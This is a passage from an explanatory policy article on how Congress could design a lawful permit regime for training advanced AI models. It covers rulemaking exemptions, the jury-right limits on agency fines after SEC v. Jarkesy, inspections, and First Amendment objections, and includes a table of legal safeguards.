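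Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. A complete exemption would be risky, because courts strike down arbitrary rules, and public comments help an agency show that it considered the evidence. Congress could instead let the agency change a threshold immediately and take comments afterwards. The CDC took this approach in 2021 when it added hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the select agent list.

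### Who can impose the fines?

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine someone for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in such cases. The Court left an exception for "public rights" and did not overrule a 1977 decision that let an agency impose fines for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules resembled a detailed building code and had no equivalent in traditional judge-made law.

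A fine for training without a permit looks more like the workplace case, because there is no old legal action for unlicensed computation. But appeals courts disagree about the exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) reports that two appeals courts have let agencies fine an air shipper of hazardous materials and a nursing home. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected in-house fines against a shop that sold flavoured vapes without federal authorisation. It wanted proof that officials had historically handled such cases without courts. That is a problem for AI regulators, because they have no such history and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a related case about a farm, which may settle part of the disagreement.

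The uncertainty can severely weaken enforcement, as it has in animal research. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her *Jarkesy* dissent that the Department of Agriculture is among several agencies that can seek civil penalties only in their own proceedings. The department's fines under the Animal Welfare Act fell sharply after the ruling. The campaign group Rise for Animals says the department can't fine laboratories until Congress changes the law. That may overstate the ruling's effect, because Courthouse News reports that a federal court in North Carolina held that *Jarkesy* does not apply to fines under the Horse Protection Act, which the department also enforces.

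Congress can avoid the problem by letting an agency sue in federal court. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), an agency may also investigate and propose a fine itself, provided the order isn't binding and the government must prove its case to a jury before collecting. The main drawback is delay, so to stop a training run within days, a regulator would need the power to suspend the permit or get an emergency court order.

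### Features that would make a permit law safer

| Feature of the law | Legal objection it addresses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Express power for a named agency to license training | The agency has exceeded its authority | Congress has to agree |
| Permits required above a level of computation or spending | The law targets what a model says | Neither number measures danger well |
| Published standards, deadlines and quick appeals | The permit is an unlawful prior restraint | Officials may have to decide before they have enough evidence |
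| Routine inspection warrants | Searches are unreasonable | Some extra paperwork |
| Fines through federal courts | The company was denied a jury | Cases take longer |
| No general ban on publishing research | The law censors science | Dangerous methods can spread |

Published standards would also make it harder for officials to favour some companies or punish others. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on its claim that the Pentagon had violated its First Amendment rights, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. A separate case is still pending. The ruling suggests that an agency could not deny a company a permit as punishment for its views, though it doesn't make training a form of speech.

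The White House has a framework it could use to review advanced models but has not disclosed how it works. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework. A company would struggle to challenge a refusal without knowing what it had to prove.

Mark and Scher add that the law should state when a developer gains a right to continue its work, because the government can't take away such a right without a fair procedure. For example, a permit could guarantee that a training run may continue unless officials find a specified danger. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars would then know what could stop the run.

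Congress could also keep the most legally vulnerable rules separate from the training permit. The permit could depend on security, containment and incident reporting, while tests of what the model can explain could be required only before release. If a court struck down the tests as a restriction on speech, the training permit could remain in force. But a company might then use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside had tested it.
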